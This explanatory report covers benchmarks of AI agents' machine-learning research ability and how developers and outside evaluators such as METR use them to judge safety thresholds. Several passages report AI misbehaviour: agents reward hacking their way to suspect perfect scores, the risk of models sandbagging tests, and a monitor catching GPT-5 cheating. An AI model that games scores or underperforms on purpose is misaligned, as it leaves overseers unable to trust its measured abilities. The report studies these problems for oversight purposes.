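# Who uses evaluations of AI ability at machine-learning research, and for what decisions

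## What the evaluations measure and who reads them

Evaluations of AI research ability test how well AI systems do the work of building and improving AI systems. People in the field call this work AI research and development, or AI R&D. It runs from choosing an idea to analysing experimental results, and it includes research on making AI systems safe. An evaluation typically tests an agent, which is a language model with tools and a control program that lets it act over many steps. Testers give the agent a task, a computer with graphics processors (GPUs) and a time limit, then score what it submits. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a scoring rule.

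The results matter to people outside the laboratories because AI systems that could do machine-learning research unaided might speed up AI progress. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI developers' safety policies list the automation of AI R&D as a capability to anticipate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) observes that the same companies are trying to automate this work.

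### The stages of AI research

Chan, Padarath and colleagues divide AI R&D into four stages. Researchers first come up with ideas and choose which to test. They then design the experiment, which mostly means writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. Running the experiment can be as simple as starting the program, but a large training run occupies many machines, and someone has to watch for signs of failure and intervene while it runs. Finally, they analyze the results, which informs the next round of ideas.

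Tests cover these stages unevenly. Chan, Padarath and colleagues judge that current benchmarks mainly measure software engineering and give little evidence about generating and ranking ideas. Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026), in *AIRS-Bench*, used a similar division into four stages to compare their own benchmark with 14 others, and they report broader coverage. They list three of the four benchmarks described below as covering every stage, and the fourth, PaperBench, as covering all but the first, because the paper supplies the idea.

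The two verdicts differ over what counts as an idea. An agent in a machine-learning competition has to think of things to try, but someone else has already picked the problem, the data and the measure of success. None of the four benchmarks tests whether an agent can pick a problem worth a month of computing time. None includes a training run across a large cluster either, and the biggest machine used in any of them has six GPUs.

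### Competitions, replications and published records

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) takes its tasks from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. The team, at OpenAI, screened 586 past competitions by hand and kept 75. The AI agent gets the competition's description and data, works for up to 24 hours and submits a file of predictions. A grading script ranks the file against the human entries and awards a medal if it meets Kaggle's thresholds. Bronze requires a place in the top 10% when a contest has a thousand teams or more, and in the top 40% when it has fewer than 250. The main score is the share of attempts that earn any medal. In 2024 the best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o1-preview, earned medals in 16.9% of attempts.

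A human baseline records how skilled people did on the same tasks. MLE-bench takes its baseline from existing competition leaderboards, which requires little extra work but allows only a rough comparison. Many entrants used their own hardware, and the agents could draw on methods that did not exist when the competitions ran, as Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, tests whether agents can replicate research. It gives them 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning and asks them to rebuild the experiments from scratch, without using the original authors' code. The team wrote a marking scheme for each paper with one of its authors. Together, the schemes contain 8,316 pass-or-fail items, which cover whether the code for a step looks correct, whether it ran, and whether the numbers match the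 paper's. The final score is a weighted average of the items. Marking one attempt by hand took tens of hours, so a language model does it for about $66, and its verdicts agree fairly well with human ones (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

The best agent in the main PaperBench test, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. For the human baseline, the team recruited eight people who held or were working towards a doctorate in machine learning. On three papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. Three papers are too few for a firm comparison, and the participants worked on the papers they felt most confident of replicating, which makes the human results look stronger.

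Meta's AIRS-Bench compares agents with the best published result on each of 20 tasks, drawn from 17 papers. Each task consists of a problem, a dataset and a measure of success. The agent gets 24 hours on one GPU, with no starting code and no information about the record-holding method. In February 2026 agents beat the published result on 4 tasks and fell short on 16, and more than four in ten submissions were invalid. Lupidi and colleagues concluded that the benchmark was far from saturation, the point at which top systems score too high for a test to tell them apart. However, their agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, which were well behind the best available by then, so some of the shortfall was due to the models. A published record is also an odd human baseline because it has no time limit, and nobody knows how many hours the record-holders spent.

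### RE-Bench as a worked example

RE-Bench's agent results are out of date, because the models it tested are from 2024. It is still the best case to learn from, because people and agents did the same tasks under the same conditions. Its developers worked at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

The benchmark consists of seven small research-engineering problems, which METR calls environments. In one, participants speed up a kernel (a short program that runs on a GPU), and in another they fine-tune the old language model GPT-2 to answer questions. Each participant, human or agent, starts with a working solution that leaves room for improvement, a machine with one to six GPUs, and a way to score their progress. METR also has a strong reference solution for each problem.

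Seconds of running time and rates of correct answers don't add up, so RE-Bench converts each result to a normalised score:

normalised score = (result − starting score) / (reference score − starting score)

In an invented example, the starting program takes 300 seconds and the reference solution takes 100. A participant who cuts the time to 150 seconds scores (150 − 300) / (100 − 300), or 0.75. Returning the starting program unchanged scores 0, matching the reference scores 1, and a program that runs in 80 seconds scores 1.1. The score is a fraction of the gap between METR's starting point and METR's own good solution, not a percentage of the best possible result.

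METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts. The experts scored above zero in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%. This is roughly the difficulty a test-maker hopes for, with most experts able to make progress within a working day but not to match the reference solution.

Wijk and colleagues compared agents with human experts by giving each side a total time budget, which it could split across several attempts, and counting only the best attempt. With a budget of two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The 32-hour human score was the best result from four experts working eight hours each, and one person working for four days might have done better or worse.

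The reversal came from the way the agents worked. They submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts did. Most of those solutions scored close to zero, but occasionally one was very good, and on the kernel problem both o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat all nine experts who tried it. Extra hours gave the agents more attempts but not better ones, while the experts kept improving. PaperBench reported the same pattern a few months later. o1 led early but mostly stopped improving after the first hour, and the human participants were ahead after 24 hours.

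Two readers could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same dataset. One could cite the two-hour result and report that AI agents outscore experts four to one at AI research, while the other could cite the 32-hour result and report that experts outscore agents two to one. The two-hour result is the better guide to whether an agent is useful for short jobs. The 32-hour result is more relevant to whether agents could replace researchers, though even 32 hours is short compared with research projects, which last weeks or months. METR has since made task length itself a measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes at a stated success rate.

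Wijk and colleagues argue that if agents do much worse than experts with equal resources, they probably cannot automate the experts' work. Matching the experts would be much weaker evidence that agents can automate it, because the seven problems are smaller than real research engineering, with clearer goals and quicker feedback. However, an hour of an agent's work costs far less than an expert's, so a comparison at equal hours can understate what an agent delivers for the money.

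### Where current systems stand

Agents in late 2026 do far better than those of 2024 on tasks with a clear score and a time limit of about a day. In October, *Humanize MLE Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported that two agents taking turns on the same files won a medal in 78.2% of MLE-bench attempts, with six hours per competition. In November, *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reported 70.7% with 24 hours and 76.0% with 48. It calls 76.0% the highest result on the complete benchmark, but the October result is higher. The discrepancy matters little because each of the 75 competitions is worth 1.3 points and the November figures come from a single run at each time limit.

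A more common mistake is to confuse the full benchmark with MLE-bench Lite, which contains only its 22 easiest competitions. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) reports that the agent Famou-Agent 2.0 led the public Lite results in June 2026 with 80.3%. On all 75 competitions, it scored 64.4% in the list Chen and colleagues compiled.

A model's score depends partly on the control program used to run it. In 2024 Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues ran GPT-4o in three different control programs and got medal rates of 8.7%, 4.4% and 0.8%. Li and colleagues found in 2026 that the control program still affected scores, though which program does better can change from one model to the next. On 16 of the competitions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash won medals in 16.7% of runs with DeepSeek's own control program and in 25.0% with a specialised one. Its successor, V4.1-Flash, reached 77.1% with DeepSeek's program and 68.8%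 with the specialised one. Testers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to get a model's best performance, and a low score can simply mean that they didn't do enough of it.

Medal rates also hide differences in performance, because a submission either earns a medal or doesn't. In the *MLE-World* (2026) study, no submission earned a medal on 9 of the 17 tasks. One method scored 9.8 points higher than another on the share of gold medals but 4.4 points lower on the average share of human entries beaten.

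AIRS-Bench scores have risen as well. In February the best agent averaged a normalised score of about 0.40. In August Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, reported 0.729 for an agent that runs small pilot experiments before it commits to a full one. "Normalised" means something different here than in RE-Bench. A score of 1 is the best published result, and 0 is the worst result that any tested agent produced. Before subtracting, the formula also replaces each raw score with a logarithm of its distance from perfection:

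φ(score) = −log₁₀ |score − best possible score|

The logarithm gives the last few points more weight. On one of the tasks, a set of arithmetic word problems, the published record is 94.2% correct. Suppose the worst agent gets 50% and another gets 90% (both invented numbers). The second agent would score about 0.90 on a linear scale, but 0.75 with the logarithm. The worst agent's result also sets the zero, so if a still worse agent joins the pool, every agent below the record scores higher without having improved. The rise from 0.40 to 0.729 is therefore not an exact measure of improvement.

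Scores also can't be compared directly between benchmarks. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's improvement by the full range of the measure. In a hypothetical case, a rise in accuracy from 60% to 80% would score 0.2 under this rule, but 1.0 under RE-Bench's if the reference solution also reached 80%.

Agents now beat some published records, but some of those wins are suspect. The agent in *AIRA_2* (2026) scored up to 0.281 on a code-generation task in AIRS-Bench, where the published best was 0.187, and the paper does not question that result. On another task, working out which noun a pronoun refers to, the agent's best run scored a perfect 1.0 against a published 0.962. According to the paper, perfect scores like this are usually due to "unfair solutions". This is usually called reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the test's designers did not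 intend.

PostTrainBench, a newer test, gives an agent a raw language model and ten hours on one GPU to train it into a useful assistant, which is then scored on seven other benchmarks. In the results that Chen and colleagues reproduce, the best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, averages 41.8, still well below the 51.1 averaged by the versions that the models' own developers trained and released. A single benchmark can change an agent's average a lot. Claude Opus 5 averaged 34.1 with only 1.5 on function calling, a skill on which models trained by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.4.

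That list doesn't include two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Both lead *RLE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering for robot learning, by a wide margin overall, but their lead is smaller on the tasks most like ordinary machine-learning engineering.

### Who reads the results

These evaluations have different intended readers. Two papers, one by Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues and one by Starace and colleagues, propose their benchmarks for use under the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which are published policies on which capabilities require which safeguards. Wijk and colleagues wanted to give developers and governments early warning. Lupidi and colleagues built AIRS-Bench to help improve research agents, and they argue that benchmarks should drive progress on agents as they have in the rest of machine learning. A large gain on AIRS-Bench is therefore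 welcome to an engineer at Meta, but it may worry someone who administers a safety framework.

Agent builders often use evaluations to compare agent designs rather than AI models. Zou and colleagues used GPT-5.4 in every run and changed only how the agents searched for improvements. A simple strategy that keeps any change that helps scored 0.192 and an elaborate tree search scored 0.193, so a builder choosing between them learns that they performed about equally well.

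Chan, Padarath and colleagues list the decisions that companies and governments face. A company may have to judge whether human review still keeps pace with what its AI systems produce, and whether to spend more on safety research. Policymakers may have to decide what companies must report, or whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI R&D.

Each reader can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is believing that AI systems can do research they cannot do, and a missed warning is failing to recognise research they can do. The last column of the table is a disputable judgement about consequences. For developers especially, that judgement depends on whose losses count, because the company bears most of the harm from a false alarm, through delay and lost sales, while much of the harm from a missed warning would fall on other people.

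| Audience | Question | Measurement | Decision | Costlier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Has this model reached a capability threshold, the level at which the safety framework requires more safeguards? | Benchmark scores before release; surveys of their own researchers | Whether to add safeguards before using or releasing the model | Missed warning: a capable model in use with too little protection |
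| Outside evaluators | Does the company's conclusion hold up? | Their own test runs, with human baselines where they can afford them | Whether to endorse or dispute the company's account | Missed warning: a mistaken all-clear that others rely on |
| Policymakers | How far has automation gone, and would anyone outside the companies know? | Published scores and company reports | What to make companies report; how much human involvement to require | Missed warning, since rules take years to prepare; a false alarm can bring overly broad restrictions |
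| Forecasters | When will AI systems be able to do most AI R&D? | Trends across successive models, including time horizons | What date to publish, and with how much uncertainty | Neither in general; it depends on who acts on the forecast |
| Agent builders | Which design gets more from the same model and budget? | MLE-bench, AIRS-Bench or FML-bench under fixed limits | Which design to develop and where to spend computing time | False alarm: months spent on a gain that came from noise or reward hacking |
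| Safety researchers | Can agents do safety research, and does it speed up as much as other AI research? | Scores on safety tasks set beside scores on other research tasks | Which work to hand to agents, and how closely to check it | False alarm: agents take over work whose faults are hard to see |

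## How developers test whether a model has reached a safety threshold

Before a company releases a model, its safety staff usually try to show that the model can't automate AI research. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set capability thresholds for this kind of automation. If the staff can show that a new model is below these thresholds, the company can release it without extra safeguards.

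### Ruling a model out

Developers argue that any model past the threshold would pass a certain test, so a new model that fails the test, even with good elicitation, is below the threshold.

A test task can be far easier than the work the threshold describes. A model that could replace a company's whole research staff could surely speed up a short GPU program as much as a good engineer does in a day, so a model that fails this task can't replace the staff. The argument is hardly weakened by benchmark tasks being smaller than real research, because the easier the task is, the safer it is to assume that a dangerous model would pass it.

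Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google treats the risk of further developing and deploying a model as acceptable if the model reaches none of the framework's capability levels. The reason given is that such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to add much to the risk of serious harm.

A pass is another matter. The argument assumes that dangerous models pass T, but not that harmless ones fail it. Suppose that before testing, the staff put the chance that a model is past the threshold at 10%. Suppose also that a model past the threshold would pass T 95% of the time, and that a model below it would pass 80% of the time, because T is easy. (All these numbers are invented.) Then:

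chance of being past the threshold after a fail = (0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 2.7%

chance of being past the threshold after a pass = (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 11.7%

If a model fails test T, the estimated probability that it has reached the threshold falls to about a quarter of its previous value. Passing barely changes the estimate, so the company learns little from the test once models start to pass it. The company can switch to a harder test, but it can then be less sure that every dangerous model would pass.

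A failed test can also understate a model's ability if the testers used poor methods. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its tests in the first year of its framework lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that it had underestimated its models by much. A model might also deliberately underperform, which testers call sandbagging. Undetected reward hacking is less of a worry here because it makes a model look more capable than it is, so the likely result is a false alarm.

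Google argues that elicitation is less of a problem for AI R&D than for other dangerous abilities. An outsider misusing a model might work harder to draw out a dangerous skill than Google's testers did, but Google doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into machine-learning research than it does. If its models could greatly speed up that research, its own researchers would probably be among the first to notice. The framework therefore allows Google to use its rate of progress as evidence alongside test scores.

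Even a sound test result goes out of date, because developers keep improving a model after they test it. Anthropic's original 2023 policy therefore required tests to show that a model was below the threshold by a safety buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because it could not confidently predict how large the buffer should be. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its real ones, to catch a model that might cross a real threshold before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google's staff assess how close it is to the real one, and they may move the alert threshold if they conclude that the model is still far from the real one.

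### Where the companies draw the line

The table summarizes the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google's framework (April 2026). Anthropic has a single threshold, which a model can cross by meeting the criterion in either of the middle columns.

| Company | Ability to do the work | Speed of AI progress | Who decides |
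|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost | Progress at twice the rate expected without AI's help, and twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of automated research | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | *High*: as good as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. *Critical*: an agent that is a superhuman research scientist | *Critical*: a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group |
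| Google DeepMind | *Automation level 1*: can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | *Acceleration level 1*: use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | An internal governance body |

Anthropic defines doubling as two years' worth of progress in one year. That is a bigger jump than it sounds, because gains in AI multiply. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that are three times as efficient:

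normal year: 3 × 3 = 9

year at double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81

If AI systems speed up research but not the construction of data centres, computing power still only triples, and better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of improvement (3 × 3 × 3). In this example, doubling the overall pace of progress requires automation to triple the pace at which methods improve.

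Anthropic has repeatedly changed the wording of its AI R&D thresholds. From March 2025 it had two. A model crossed the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The February 2026 version referred instead to compressing two years of progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean doubling what each researcher gets done. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Researchers who get twice as much done don't necessarily double that rate, for instance because they still have to share the same GPUs.

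The latest change, which took effect on 8 July 2026, settled a harder case, in which AI tools greatly speed up progress while something else slows it down by as much. If good ideas became scarce and halved the pace of research, and AI tools then doubled it, the overall pace would be the same as before, and Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. The company explains in a note that it wants to detect the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, which then speed it up further. If the overall pace is flat, it may well stay flat. Anthropic admits in the same note that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

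This reasoning makes sense if runaway progress is the only concern. But under the new wording Anthropic could owe half its progress to its own models and still be below the threshold. The timing is awkward too. The change came one week before the cut-off date for Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026. (Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, to explain how large it thinks the risks from its models are.)

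Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviewed that report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He found the new wording "harder to parse but fine", but objects more to the habit of revising. He expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way round it. Safety frameworks began as advance commitments of the form "if X happens, we will do Y", and he argues that a company should honour them even when it thinks a particular case shouldn't count. He accepts that companies sometimes have good reason to relax a rule, but thinks they should need much stronger grounds to do so, especially when a decision is pending.

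If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have to get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers the model and leaves out important information. If the company also had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind, it would have to delay development until it could make a strong case that the catastrophic risk was contained.

OpenAI's High level measures how much more each researcher gets done, which Anthropic's threshold does not. A company could reach the High level even if overall progress had barely sped up. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though some of his colleagues disagree. That estimate would be relevant to OpenAI's High level, but it wouldn't show that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. OpenAI's Critical level requires much faster progress than Anthropic's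 threshold does. If automated research tripled the pace of progress, Anthropic would count its threshold as crossed, but the speedup would still be too small to meet OpenAI's speed criterion for Critical.

If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before deploying it. If it reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

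Google's wording leaves more to judgement. It puts no number on "substantially", and "any team" could mean every team or just one. The acceleration level also depends on what has already happened, whereas Anthropic's threshold applies if the company observes or expects the doubling. However, Google's framework says explicitly that a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. It lists automating machine-learning research as an example of "high-risk" internal use, which needs a safety review much like a public release does.

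### Who runs the tests and who judges them

OpenAI and Google have relied largely on the kinds of tests described in the previous section. In August 2025, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results and safety findings at release. It included results on MLE-bench, PaperBench and a set of internal problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 was below the High threshold for self-improvement. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro on RE-Bench in November 2025 and found that it outperformed its predecessor but was still below the alert threshold. Both companies have since released much stronger models, so these results illustrate the method but provide little evidence about today's models.

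In every case the company makes the final judgement about its own model. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the model. They send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. These two bodies have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose the same risks anyway.

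A forum post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, criticizes this arrangement. It points out that, according to the GPT-5.5 system card, outside groups tested the model for biological and cyber risks, but nobody outside OpenAI tested it for self-improvement. It also objects that OpenAI doesn't explain how a "superhuman research-scientist" differs from a model that is already superhuman at narrow tasks. This second objection is hard to dismiss, because testers can't rule a model out without a description of what a dangerous model would be able to do.

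### Anthropic's tests run out

Anthropic's publications from November 2025 to August 2026 show what happens when models start to pass the tests used to rule out a safety threshold. Under early versions of its policy, the company tested models on tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Later it used machine-learning problems with numerical scores, such as speeding up a kernel or improving a forecast. While models did badly on these problems, the company could conclude with some confidence that they hadn't reached the threshold.

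By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, test scores alone were no longer enough to determine whether a model had crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold then in force. Anthropic therefore also asked 18 employees, most of them heavy users of its coding tool. None thought the model had crossed the threshold, although half said it had at least doubled their productivity.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed that Opus 4.5 was below the threshold but objected that the evidence in the system card was weak. His criticism is fair, even though the conclusion was probably right. People who had worked with the model could see that it couldn't replace a researcher, but readers who had only the system card had to trust 18 Anthropic employees. If a more capable model came with the same kind of evidence, readers would be unable to tell if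 the conclusion had become false.

Anthropic had conceded part of this in the card itself, and did so again in February 2026, when it decided that its next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was also below the threshold. It wrote that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult", and that it had to rely on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". At the launch of Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than that one, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Such a report analyzes how a model with bad goals might do damage and what would stop it. The policy required this analysis only once a model crossed the threshold. Writing the reports either way is a reasonable response to the uncertainty because the safety case no longer depends entirely on whether the model has crossed an indistinct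 threshold.

The survey became more important with each model. For its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 members of staff. One question was whether the model could become a "drop-in L4" within three months, given better tools and control programs. L4 is a junior job grade, so a drop-in L4 could take over a junior researcher's job. None of the 16 thought the model could do this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) observes that Anthropic's case rested mainly on these 16 people because models had saturated most of the task suites. The review also found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

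Sixteen people is a small sample. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random, at the usual 95% confidence level a unanimous "no" would be consistent with about one in six of all staff saying "yes". The choice of people matters at least as much as the sample size. Heavy users know best what a model can do, but they also work for the company that wants to release it.

The survey can still rule out that a model has reached a threshold, using staff opinion instead of a test score. By late February, Anthropic had raised the threshold from replacing an entry-level researcher to replacing its entire research staff. A model that can't do one junior researcher's job can't do everyone's, so a "no" to the easier question also rules out the higher threshold. But it doesn't show that the model is below the threshold for speed. The pace of progress could double without a model replacing anyone, if every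 researcher used models to run many more experiments.

The task suites stopped being useful for showing that a model was below the threshold when Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model whose system card appeared in April 2026. Hugo Bowne-Anderson's *Section 2*, a set of notes on the card, records that the model beat the best human performance on all of Anthropic's automated research tasks. On the kernel problem, its best program ran 399 times as fast as the starting version, compared with 252 times for Opus 4.5 and 190 times for the newer Opus 4.6.

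The kernel problem wasn't saturated, in the sense that these models still scored differently on it. But nobody knows how large a speed-up a model would have to achieve before it could replace a research staff. The best human result was the only meaningful reference point, so once a model had beaten it, a higher score could not help Anthropic rule anything out. The drop from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 also suggests that a best-ever result on one problem is a poor measure of general research ability.

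Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview still placed the model below the threshold. According to Bowne-Anderson's notes, one reason was that the model couldn't substitute for Anthropic's researchers, particularly the senior ones. AI capabilities had also been improving faster than the earlier trend, but the company attributed this to advances by human researchers. His notes on the autonomy assessment add that Anthropic surveyed 18 staff this time and argued that making people about four times as productive would not double the rate of progress, because of diminishing returns. Anthropic said it was less confident that this model was below the threshold than it had been for any earlier model.

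The point about diminishing returns is plausible, and the arithmetic of the factor of 81 supports it. The claim that human researchers deserve the credit is harder to check, because they were using Claude. If someone has a good idea and Claude writes the code to test it in an afternoon, the company has to decide how much of the result is due to the person. This matters because, under Anthropic's policy, a doubling counts only if automation plausibly explains much of it.

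When a company's tests can no longer show whether a model has reached a threshold, the company can also say that it doesn't know. In August 2026, after testing a new model and taking advice from experts, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that the model was at the Critical level for cyber capabilities, though it did not claim to have shown this. The announcement put the burden of proof on the evidence for safety, where the original argument had placed it. Anthropic, by contrast, has become less sure with each of its recent verdicts on AI R&D but still concludes that its models are below the threshold.

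### Is research at Anthropic twice as fast?

Between its main reports, Anthropic can clear a model by comparing it with an earlier one. According to *The audits behind Claude Opus 5's numbers* (2026), the system card for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, put the model's AI R&D abilities on a par with those of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 to be below the threshold, so it concluded that Opus 5 was too. The method is quick and logically sound, but any error in the judgment of Mythos 5 carries over to Opus 5.

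The August 2026 Risk Report re-examined the question for Anthropic's most capable models, including one that the company has no plans to release. The report calls it Model 2 and describes it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". The size of the improvement depends on the measure. Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher on a general index of capability, which he equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't bother to give it a wide range of other skills.

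If he is right, a general index could understate the ability that the threshold is about. However, Mythos 5 oddly scored lower on the substitution test than the older Mythos Preview, which got 54.8%. A score of 62.8% also doesn't mean that the model could replace 62.8% of the staff, because the part it can't do might be the hardest part of the job, such as deciding which experiments are worth running.

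Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude now writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into Anthropic's products and systems. Anthropic says AI has made its research significantly faster, but it doesn't believe the work is moving twice as fast as it would without AI. On that basis, it concluded that its models had not met the safety threshold and rated the risk as low.

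The claim fits the wording of the policy. The threshold for speed isn't crossed unless progress is at twice the rate expected without AI, whatever the historical comparison shows. Anthropic also made the historical comparison. A post on the forum LessWrong summarising the report says the capabilities of Anthropic's models have been growing faster than a straight line, but not by enough to count as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress".

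Acceleration has a big advantage over a set of tasks because research can always go faster, so models can't saturate the measure. It also measures what the threshold is about, so nobody has to extrapolate from a small coding problem to a whole research department. But acceleration is much harder to measure. Anyone with the same machine can check a result from the kernel test, whereas Anthropic has to estimate how fast it would be moving without AI, since nobody can observe that. The last period in which its researchers worked without much help from AI is also getting further in the past.

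An estimate close to the threshold is weaker evidence that a company is below it than a model's failure on a test is. Suppose a company estimated that AI made its progress 1.6 times as fast, give or take 0.5 (both numbers are invented). The company would probably be below the threshold, but it could not rule out having crossed it. In 2024, when models fell well short of human experts on day-long tasks, an error of that size would not have mattered.

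Anthropic said in the August report that it was less confident than before because task-based evaluations no longer capture the gains in its models' abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Much of the evidence now comes from inside Anthropic, including how its staff work and how fast they think they would work without Claude. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report. Mowshowitz notes that it did not request one for the August report, and says it should at least request one for the next.

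## How outside evaluators check the companies' conclusions

A company that judges its own model has a stake in the result. If Anthropic finds that a model has crossed its AI R&D threshold, it takes on extra obligations that its competitors don't have. In November 2026 it was also about to sell shares to the public, in what could be the biggest such offering ever, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Even honest staff choosing between two defensible readings of an ambiguous survey can settle on the convenient one without noticing. Outside evaluators without such a stake should therefore be able to test the model themselves and examine the company's reasoning.

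While models were still failing the tests, outside evaluators with access to a model could do much of the checking by running their own tests. Anthropic now relies on staff surveys and estimates of how fast its research is moving, so evaluators also need the company's records.

### What each level of access allows

Anyone with an account can test a public model and publish the results without asking the developer. METR, the organisation behind RE-Bench, tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without company involvement, according to its *Featured Research*. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also tested public models for abilities that could speed up AI research.

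Testing a public model shows an evaluator what anyone with the same access could get it to do, but it doesn't cover whatever the company keeps for itself. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks these models defeat the argument that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. Someone who looked only at public models could still make that argument.

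Evaluators with access to an unreleased model can look for problems before customers use it. METR tested GPT-5 this way. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning and detected many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

Test results can mislead for reasons that only the developer knows. For example, the developer might have trained the model on similar tasks. METR therefore sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions, and the answers made METR more confident in its measurements. An evaluator at this level still has to take the company's word for some facts about how the model was developed.

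With internal company data, an evaluator can study questions that no test of a model can answer, such as whether Anthropic's research is moving twice as fast as it would without AI. For an assessment in autumn 2026, Anthropic provided METR with benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and training efficiency, staff surveys, figures for spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews. METR's list, which Mowshowitz quotes, also includes a few requests that Anthropic turned down as too sensitive. The interviews excluded some topics for the same reason.

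Evaluators who get more access of one kind don't necessarily get the others. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentary on the assessment, Markus Brinsa (2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR instead took the models' scores from Anthropic's records. It could say a good deal about the pace of Anthropic's research, but it had less first-hand experience of those models than an ordinary customer has of a released one.

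### The review of the February report

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR began reviewing that argument on 6 March, when a small team received a confidential supplement to the report. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the supplement contained an internal critique of the report, some results from monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the questions from a survey of Anthropic staff, with details of how the company had followed up on the answers. METR also drew on an earlier review, for which Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions.

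METR published its verdict in May. It agreed that the risk was very low, but it didn't think the report had shown this.

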